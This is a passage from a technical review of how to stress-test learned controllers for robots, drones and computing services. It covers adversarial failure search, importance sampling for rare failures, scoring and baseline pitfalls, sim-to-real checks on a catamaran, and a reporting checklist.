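where δ₀ is the nominal condition. Γ is the lowest score of any run with deviation δ, and a negative score means that the run violated a requirement. If a car must stay below 3 m/s and its top speed in a run is 2.8 m/s, for example, the run scores 0.2.

Varying one parameter at a time can overestimate the margin. Suppose a controller fails once the relative errors in motor strength and payload add up to 30%. Varying each alone gives a limit of 30%, but the nearest failure is at 15% error in both, a distance of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 21%.

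The search has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a set of deviations.
2. For each deviation, the lower layer searches for the run with the lowest score, for example by varying the starting state.
3. The upper layer uses the scores and the distances from the nominal condition to propose new deviations, and the search repeats until it has used up its budget.

Scores alone can be a poor guide to where to search further. On a simulated car, two deviations in steering and speed response had almost the same distance from the nominal condition (0.190 and 0.184) and lowest score (0.130 and 0.125). But the car's worst path changed more under the first deviation, where its similarity to the nominal worst path was 0.900, compared with 0.995 under the second. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues suggest searching further in the direction of the first, because the controller is probably less well adapted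 to it.

The tests covered six simulated systems and compared the method with a one-layer search that adds distance and score into a single objective. Each method had three runs of up to 10,000 simulations. On the CarCircle task, the nearest failure found by the one-layer search was at a normalised distance of 0.143. The two-layer search found one at 0.102, or at 0.068 when it also used the similarity of paths. Using similarity reduced the distance in four of the six systems and increased it in the other two.

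These distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest failure. A failure close to the nominal condition may still be extremely unlikely, because the lower layer searches for the worst run regardless of its probability.

### The most likely failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. The last two require a probability model of the disturbances, such as one describing how often gusts of each strength occur.

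Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In a master's thesis, Moss credits Ritchie Lee of NASA Ames with developing it. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* explains that the method treats the search as a Markov decision process, so reinforcement learning can solve it. In a typical version, the search chooses a disturbance at each step and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. It also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. If the disturbances are independent, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the most likely sequence that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

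Suppose gusts at successive steps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Apart from a constant, a gust of strength w contributes −w²/2 to the log-likelihood of the sequence. If a single gust of 4 m/s can crash a drone, that sequence scores −8. If four gusts of 1.5 m/s in a row can also crash it, they score −4.5, which makes them about 33 times as likely. A sweep of single gusts would find only the first kind of crash. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) included a similar case, in which a series of unlucky observation errors leads a controller to let two aircraft collide.

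### Reweighting rare failures

The most likely failure may still be very rare, and a certifier will want to know how rare. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that ordinary random trials are often impractical for estimating that probability because so few end in failure.

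Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If p is the true distribution of disturbances and q the distribution used in the test, the estimated failure probability is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ 1_F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the sequence of disturbances in trial i and 1_F is 1 if the trial fails and 0 otherwise. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use this formula with a q derived from a learned adversary.

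Suppose a gust can hit a drone at each of four moments, with a probability of 1% each time, and the drone crashes if at least three gusts hit. The true crash probability is about 3.97 in a million, so an ordinary simulation would produce one crash in roughly 252,000 flights. The tester raises the probability of a gust to 50% and simulates 1,600 flights. The expected results are as follows.

| Gusts in the flight | Crashes | Weight p/q of each crash | Total weight |
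|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 400 | (0.01/0.5)³ × (0.99/0.5) = 0.00001584 | 0.006336 |
| Four | 100 | (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 0.00000016 | 0.000016 |

Dividing the total weight of 0.006352 by 1,600 gives an estimated crash probability of 3.97 in a million, although 31% of the simulated flights crashed. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 135 million flights to reach the same precision.

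The method can also give a wrong estimate with a small standard error. Suppose the drone crashes whenever a sensor fails, which happens on one flight in 10,000, and the tester has made gusts more common but not sensor failures. The true crash probability is now about 104 in a million. But there is an 85% chance that none of the 1,600 flights includes a sensor failure, and the estimate will then still be around 4 in a million. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues warn in general terms in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* that importance sampling can fail when the test distribution doesn't cover the important outcomes.

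The tester therefore needs a good q, and usually has to derive it from the simulations. The cross-entropy method starts with a rough distribution, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out that this method may not work when there are several distinct kinds of failure or many variables. Delecki and colleagues let q depend on the current state, so the test can, for example, make strong gusts common only when the drone is close to a wall.

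The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings these methods into one framework. The tester first formulates the validation problem in a common structure, then searches for failures and estimates their probability by sampling. The book also covers formal methods, including reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system could reach.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

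One objection to adversarial testing is that the worst disturbance may never occur. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller that performs worse in real flight because it was trained against physically impossible conditions. Even an adversary limited to small pushes can time them with a precision that wind lacks. In the simple system above, 18 pushes with random signs would alternate throughout only once in about 131,000 attempts.

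One reply is to impose physical limits. Shi and colleagues rule out forces of 10,000 N on a 50 kg robot and limit how quickly the disturbance can change. In their attack on the competition controller, each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 s. They also penalise large weights in the adversary's network, which makes its output smoother. Without this penalty, the output tended to switch between its two extremes, unlike the orientation errors they had measured. The competition between falsification tools reported in *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait et al., 2026) similarly has one set of tests with arbitrary input signals and another with constrained signals.

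Limits on disturbances do not distinguish common disturbances from rare ones, since anything within the limits is equally acceptable. The likelihood reward in adaptive stress testing does, but only as well as the probability model allows. A model in which successive gusts are independent will underestimate the probability of long runs of wind from one direction, so the search may miss the crashes that such wind causes.

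The objection is strongest when someone uses an adversary's success rate to predict how often a robot will fail. The adversary toppled ANYmal every time, so the robot cannot withstand every sequence of pushes up to 100 N per axis, but this does not show that it will often fall in use. An engineer can examine the sequence of pushes to judge whether anything similar could happen in practice.

### When a search finds no failure

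A failed search shows only that a particular method found no failure in the simulations it ran. In an experiment by Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the one-layer search ran 30,000 simulations over three runs without finding a violation. With the same number of simulations, the two-layer search found 74 violations, the nearest at a normalised distance of only 0.026. A tester who used only the one-layer search could easily have declared the controller safe.

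Repairing one weakness can also leave another in place. Shi and colleagues trained a controller against random pushes that were mostly forwards or backwards. Their first adversary made it fall by pushing it to the left. After further training against this adversary, the controller withstood leftward pushes better, but a second adversary made it fall to the right. Each adversary tended to converge on one strategy, so repeating the search with different random seeds or rewards improves the chance of finding other weaknesses.

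Random trials support a confidence limit on the failure rate, but an adversarial search that finds no failures usually does not, because its trials are not independent draws from the disturbances the robot will meet. Some tools offer probabilistic guarantees, which Khandait et al. (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, discuss separately from the ordinary results. Without such a guarantee, a tester can check the search by running it on a controller with a known weakness, such as one trained without sideways pushes. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

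## How can the scoring or the set-up give a wrong answer?

Even a sweep that covers the right disturbances can rank controllers wrongly. Under some scoring rules, a controller can get a better score by falling over quickly. In some comparisons, a controller looks robust only because the other one has stopped working. Several of these errors appear in published studies, and most are easy to avoid.

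### A score that can rise when the pole falls

Glossop and colleagues gave each step of a cart-pole episode a score of exp(−J), where J is a weighted sum of the squared errors and the squared force. They then averaged over the steps that the episode lasted:

episode score = (1/L) Σ exp(−Jᵢ)

The episode score is the total reward divided by the episode length L, which is 250 steps if the pole stays up and smaller if the episode ends early. A controller that drops the pole can therefore score higher than one that keeps it up. For example, a controller that receives 0.95 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole has a total of 19 and a score of 0.95, while one that receives 0.90 per step for all 250 steps has a total of 225 and a score of 0.90.

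Under constant pushes, a controller that fails early can easily score higher than one that keeps the pole up but leaves the cart away from its target. The controller that keeps the pole up loses points at every remaining step.

Glossop explains that SAC failed quickly under large step disturbances and scored higher because the sum was divided by fewer steps. The same happened when a sawtooth wave pushed on the pole. When the sawtooth wave disturbed the actions instead, SAC took longer to steady the pole and scored lower. The scores therefore don't reliably rank the controllers at magnitudes where some of them fail. PPO's strong result under action steps is more reliable, because recordings at 4.5 N show PPO steadying the pole and SAC dropping it.

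The simplest remedy is to divide by all 250 steps even if the controller falls early, which gives 0.076 for the controller that fell and 0.90 for the other. This works because no step can score below zero, so the missing steps get the lowest possible score. It would fail for a score made of penalties. A controller that loses 2 points per step and falls after 20 steps would end on −40, a better score than the −125 of one that loses 0.5 points per step for the full episode. With such a score, the tester has to apply the highest penalty to every missing step or report survival separately.

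### When a larger change looks easier

A controller's error can be smaller under a larger disturbance, although testers usually expect the opposite. When Glossop and colleagues multiplied the cart-pole's parameters by 1.5, PPO's error was 17.27, but when they multiplied them by 8, it was 6.88. A tester who tried only these two settings might conclude that PPO copes better with the larger change.

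Among the controllers trained with domain randomisation, the error also fell for the one trained on the low range, but it rose as expected for those trained on the medium and high ranges. So the error fell only for the two controllers that were already doing badly at 1.5 times. This may be because, once a controller has lost control, the error mainly measures how violently the machine moves.

The equations of motion make this plausible. With no force on the cart, a small lean doubles roughly every 0.21 s on the lighter machine (1.5 times the nominal parameters) and every 0.49 s on the heavier one (8 times). The same force also accelerates the heavier machine less than a fifth as much as the lighter one. Yet the heavier machine is much harder to balance. A force of 5 N can recover a lean of up to 17 degrees on the lighter machine, but only 3 degrees on the heavier one.

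Another possible explanation is that the changes partly cancel out, since Glossop and colleagues found that scaling the pole's length and mass together gave lower errors than scaling one alone. If the software ended some episodes early, the errors would also cover different lengths of time. Survival rates and the time until the pole fell would help distinguish between these explanations.

A second measurement of this kind is useful in any sweep. If the error falls as the disturbance grows, the tester should check whether the controller is recovering or still failing, but with a smaller error. Testing several magnitudes between the extremes also helps. Glossop and colleagues found that the quadrotor controllers generally did better with more action noise, so a surprising curve does not necessarily mean there is a mistake in the software.

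### Newtons, metres and radians

Glossop and colleagues found more robustness to action disturbances than to observation disturbances, but the two don't even have the same units.

A simple controller shows how much depends on the units. Suppose it reads only the pole's lean x and applies a force u = −kx. If the sensor adds an error e, the force becomes

u = −k(x + e) = −kx − ke.

The sensor error e has exactly the same effect as a motor error of −ke. If k is 40 N per radian, a sensor error of 0.1 rad acts like a motor error of 4 N in size, so a controller that can just withstand one can just withstand the other. On a graph in newtons and radians, the limits would be 4 and 0.1, and the controller would appear much more robust to action disturbances. With the lean measured in degrees, the limits would be 4 and 5.7, and the controller would appear more robust to observation errors.

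A neural network's response is not exactly proportional to its input, but the same reasoning holds approximately for small errors around a given state. The finding of Glossop and colleagues therefore applies to the ranges they tested and does not establish that learned controllers in general are less robust to sensor disturbances than to motor disturbances.

A tester can compare the limits fairly by dividing each by the largest error expected in use. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 rad and the motor to 1 N, the limit of 0.1 rad is 5 times the expected error and the limit of 4 N is 4 times. These ratios don't depend on the units, and they are more useful than the limits themselves to an engineer deciding whether to buy a better sensor or a better motor.

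### Controllers with little to lose

A result by Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, helps to explain why measuring robustness by lost performance favours weak controllers. If a change in the dynamics alters a controller's expected return from J to Ĵ, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) · D · V

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and D measures how much the change affects the probabilities of the next state. V is the value range, the difference between the returns a controller can expect from its best and worst states. They prove a similar limit for disturbed observations.

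A small value range guarantees a small loss, but a controller can have a small range because it does badly from every state, not only because it does well from every state. Ying and colleagues tested robots with altered masses and with noise in their observations. They write that two algorithms, VPG and PG-CMDP, "stay robust" because their value ranges are low, but add that the values themselves are also low. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, VPG's average return without disturbances was 628.6, compared with 2,946.3 for PPO. PPO could lose 78% of its return and still do better than an undisturbed VPG. The gap was even larger on the four-legged Ant, where VPG averaged 12.8 and PPO 3,372.2.

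Measuring the loss in points instead of percentages would not help, because a controller that falls from 30 points to 29 loses less by either measure than one that falls from 3,000 to 2,400.

CPPO, the algorithm that Ying and colleagues propose, avoids this problem in training by setting a minimum for the average return of the worst episodes. It does not lower the value of the best states, which they point out would shrink the range but conflict with the aim of a high return. CPPO had the highest return without disturbances on all five robots, including 3,194.0 on Walker2d.

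Testers can avoid the trap by plotting the return itself against the size of the disturbance, as Ying and colleagues also do. They can then choose the lowest return acceptable in use and find the disturbance size at which each controller's return falls below it. A controller that never reaches that return, even without disturbances, has no robustness margin.

### Averages over the trials that finished

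Averages over successful trials, which can favour robots that freeze, can also make a controller appear to improve as the disturbance grows.

Suppose a drone makes 100 flights at each wind speed, 60 along a sheltered route and 40 along an exposed one. At 4 m/s it completes every flight, with an average position error of 10 cm on the sheltered route and 30 cm on the exposed one. At 6 m/s the error on the sheltered route rises to 14 cm, and the drone crashes on every flight along the exposed route.

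| Wind speed | Flights completed | Average error of completed flights | Median error, with crashes ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 100 | 18 cm | 10 cm |
| 6 m/s | 60 | 14 cm | 14 cm |

The average error falls because it no longer includes the difficult flights. Ranking each crash as worse than every completed flight avoids this, and the median error then rises from 10 to 14 cm. But the median still doesn't show that 40 flights crashed, so the number of completed flights has to be reported with it. If more than half of the flights crash, the median error is undefined, which is less misleading than a small average.

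The software can also remove failures without the tester noticing, because a run that crashes the simulator or never ends may be missing from the results file. The number of trials started should therefore equal the number completed plus the number that failed, timed out or stopped for technical reasons.

### One starting state and a range chosen by hand

Glossop's tests used a single starting state and fixed wave directions for all the controllers, but these conditions may be harder for some controllers than for others. For example, the sawtooth wave on the actions always pushed in the positive direction.

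Suppose a controller can bring the pole back from up to 12 degrees on either side, and a push tips the pole 10 degrees to the right. If the pole starts 5 degrees to the left, it ends up 5 degrees to the right and the controller recovers easily. If it starts 5 degrees to the right, it reaches 15 degrees and falls. A tester who used only one of these starting states would report either complete success or complete failure.

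The remedy is to draw one list of starting states and directions and use it for every controller. The list should reflect the situations expected in use. Testing a walking robot from many states in which it is about to fall would be misleading if it rarely gets into them.

Tuning the disturbance range by hand, as Glossop did, is a sensible way to find a limit, but it can distort an average over the range. A tester who has seen the results may, even unintentionally, end the range where a preferred controller is still ahead.

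It is safer to find a suitable range in a few trial runs, write it down, and then run the sweep with new random seeds. If the application sets the range, as when a drone may legally fly only up to a certain wind speed, the range doesn't need tuning.

### A baseline that did nothing

Sometimes a test gives a wrong answer because the tester compares the controller with an unsuitable baseline. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, studied learned controllers that run computing services, for example by deciding how many copies of a service to run or which job to start next. The disturbances were delayed measurements, workloads with more very long jobs, and falsified observations.

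Before the disturbed tests, Khilji and colleagues wrote down nine predictions, each stating that a learned controller would lose more than a conventional one under a given disturbance. They also fixed the measure, the magnitude and the statistical test. Seven of the predictions failed. Khilji and colleagues argue that this isn't good evidence for learned controllers, although it seems to be.

The way test software handles invalid decisions can distort a comparison between controllers. One test compared DeepRM, a learned controller that allocates computing resources to jobs, with Tetris*, a rule that packs jobs together. Without disturbances, the average job slowdown was 36.5 with DeepRM and 61.0 with Tetris*, so DeepRM led by 24.5. With delayed observations, its lead grew to 195.7. But the test software took no action when an outdated decision no longer worked, which left Tetris* idle in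 68.6% of the disturbed steps.

Khilji and colleagues then changed this rule so that the software started the first job that fitted. DeepRM's lead shrank by about 63%, to roughly 72, so most of its apparent advantage had come from the way the software injected the delay.

The results for an autoscaler designed by Rossi and colleagues depended even more on which controller it was compared with. An autoscaler adds copies of a service when demand rises and removes them when it falls. With measurements delayed by 10 s, the learned autoscaler's cost was 965 units lower than that of the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator, but only 23 units lower than that of a controller modelled on the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services.

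The threshold rule reacted to old measurements and swung back and forth between the smallest and largest permitted number of copies. The Kubernetes-style controller ignores small deviations and waits before removing copies, so it did not swing like this. It was also cheaper than the learned autoscaler in the undisturbed test, under the other two disturbances and, with some settings, under the delay.

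The published autoscaler keeps learning while it runs, and stopping that learning reversed its comparison with the threshold rule. In the undisturbed test, freezing raised its cost from 204.1 to 608.9 units. Under the delay, the frozen copy's cost was 233.7 units higher than the threshold rule's. Freezing is the right procedure for a controller that will be frozen in use, but here it tested a different controller from the published one.

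The choice of magnitude also mattered, because a study with only one setting could have favoured either scheduler. Decima, which schedules jobs made up of several dependent stages, had a large lead over a simple rival at the main delay setting of 1.0, but at 0.25 the rival was faster in 24 of 30 paired runs. Khilji and colleagues had committed in advance to reporting any such reversal.

A combined score can hide a drawback that matters in practice. The autoscaler's score gave 90% of the weight to missed service targets, 9% to resources and 1% to changes in the number or size of copies. In the undisturbed test, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes per test period, compared with 56 for the threshold rule, but their low weight meant they barely affected the total score. Listing the three quantities separately would let an operator decide how much the changes matter.

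These cases concern software, but a robot's baseline can fail in the same way. A learned controller's lead over the baseline can grow because the learned controller is robust or because the baseline has collapsed, so the tester should plot both controllers' results and not just the difference. A brief look at the baseline's behavior under the disturbance would have shown that the packing rule was idle and the threshold rule was swinging.

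### From the simulator to the water

The results of every sweep in a simulator depend on how accurately the simulator models the machine. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, checked their simulator's accuracy with a 1.35 m catamaran that collects floating waste. Its learned controller sets the thrust of two propellers, and a trial succeeds if the vessel passes within 15 cm of its target.

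The tests covered 14 conditions with 15 target positions each, for a total of 210 trials in simulation and 210 matching trials on the water. In both, software generated the target positions that a camera would have reported, so differences between the results could not come from the lighting or the image recognition. The table shows seven of the conditions. Effort is the total thrust command per metre of distance to the target, and excess rotation is the turning beyond what the vessel needed to face the target.

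| Condition | Success, simulation / water | Effort, simulation / water | Excess rotation on the water (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 1.00 / 1.00 | 32.5 / 32.9 | 0.18 |
| Controller trained without the thrust rate limit | 0.93 / 0.73 | 58.5 / 64.4 | 2.15 |
| The same, with position readings delayed by 0.1 s | 0.67 / 0.60 | 60.4 / 64.0 | 2.06 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 1.00 / 0.93 | 52.2 / 53.1 | 0.32 |
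| Load 10 cm off centre | 1.00 / 1.00 | 35.6 / 41.0 | 0.28 |
| Camera error of up to 50 pixels | 1.00 / 1.00 | 32.5 / 33.6 | 0.36 |
| Weaker thruster, off-centre load and camera error together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 57.1 / 54.9 | 0.63 |

The second and third conditions used a controller trained in a simulator where thrust responded immediately to commands. On the real vessel, a microcontroller limits how quickly the thrust command can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to 2 s. On the water, the controller swung the vessel from side to side, used almost twice the effort and missed 4 of 15 targets.

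The same controller missed only one target in simulation, but with 15 trials each, this difference could easily be chance. The swinging and the extra effort were nearly as large in simulation as on the water, because Batista and colleagues had included the rate limit in their test simulator. They discovered the limit by measuring the signals that the microcontroller sent to the motors. The simulator used to train this controller had no such limit, so a sweep there would probably have missed the problem, however strong the injected disturbances were.

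The other controller, trained with the rate limit, transferred well. It reached every target in simulation and all but one on the water on the first approach, with an average final distance of at most 8 cm in each condition. It also tolerated camera errors of up to 50 pixels, while errors in the field data stayed within about 10 pixels. Reporting a disturbance this way is useful because readers can compare it directly with what the vessel meets in use.

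The simulator predicted the increase in effort from a disturbance less accurately than it predicted the success rate. With the load 10 cm off centre, effort rose by 9% in simulation but by 25% on the water. Batista and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the simulator did not model. The difference could affect how long a battery-powered vessel can work.

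The scoring counts time and effort only for the first approach to the target. In the one failed trial with the weakened thruster, the vessel turned round and reached the target later, but the scoring leaves out the extra journey. It probably understates time and effort most for the controller trained without the rate limit, because that controller missed most often.

The reported gaps between simulation and reality can also hide prediction errors. They are differences between the averages for each condition, so if the vessel used more effort than predicted for one target and less for another, the errors cancel out. Because the trials are matched, this could be avoided by averaging the size of the difference for each target.

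All the successful conditions used one trained controller, chosen arbitrarily from five that performed similarly in training. Each target appeared in only one trial per condition, so the results don't show how much identical runs vary. Sahin and colleagues repeated a drive with the same settings and found that this variation can be large. Apart from the missing rate limit, the disturbances rarely caused failure, so the study supports robustness at the tested magnitudes but doesn't show how much stronger the disturbances could get before the controller fails.

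### A reporting checklist

A report on a disturbance sweep should let a reader check for each of these errors. The following list covers the main ones:

- State how the score treats an episode that ends early, and give survival and the time to failure next to it.
- Show the results at every magnitude tested, including any at which the controller improved or the ranking reversed.
- Give each disturbance in physical units, and compare it with the largest value expected in use.
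- Report absolute performance with and without disturbances, not only the loss.
- Account for every trial started, including crashes, timeouts and runs that never finished.
- List the starting states and the directions of the disturbances, and say whether the range was fixed before or after the first results.
- Describe what the baseline did under the disturbance, how the software handled delayed or impossible actions, and whether any controller was still learning.
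- Keep failures, time, effort and wear on the machine separate before combining them into one score.
- Name the limits of the motors and sensors that the simulator includes, and say which of them someone has measured on the real machine.
- Give the number of training runs and of repeated trials, and say whether the tests included combined disturbances or a search for the worst case.
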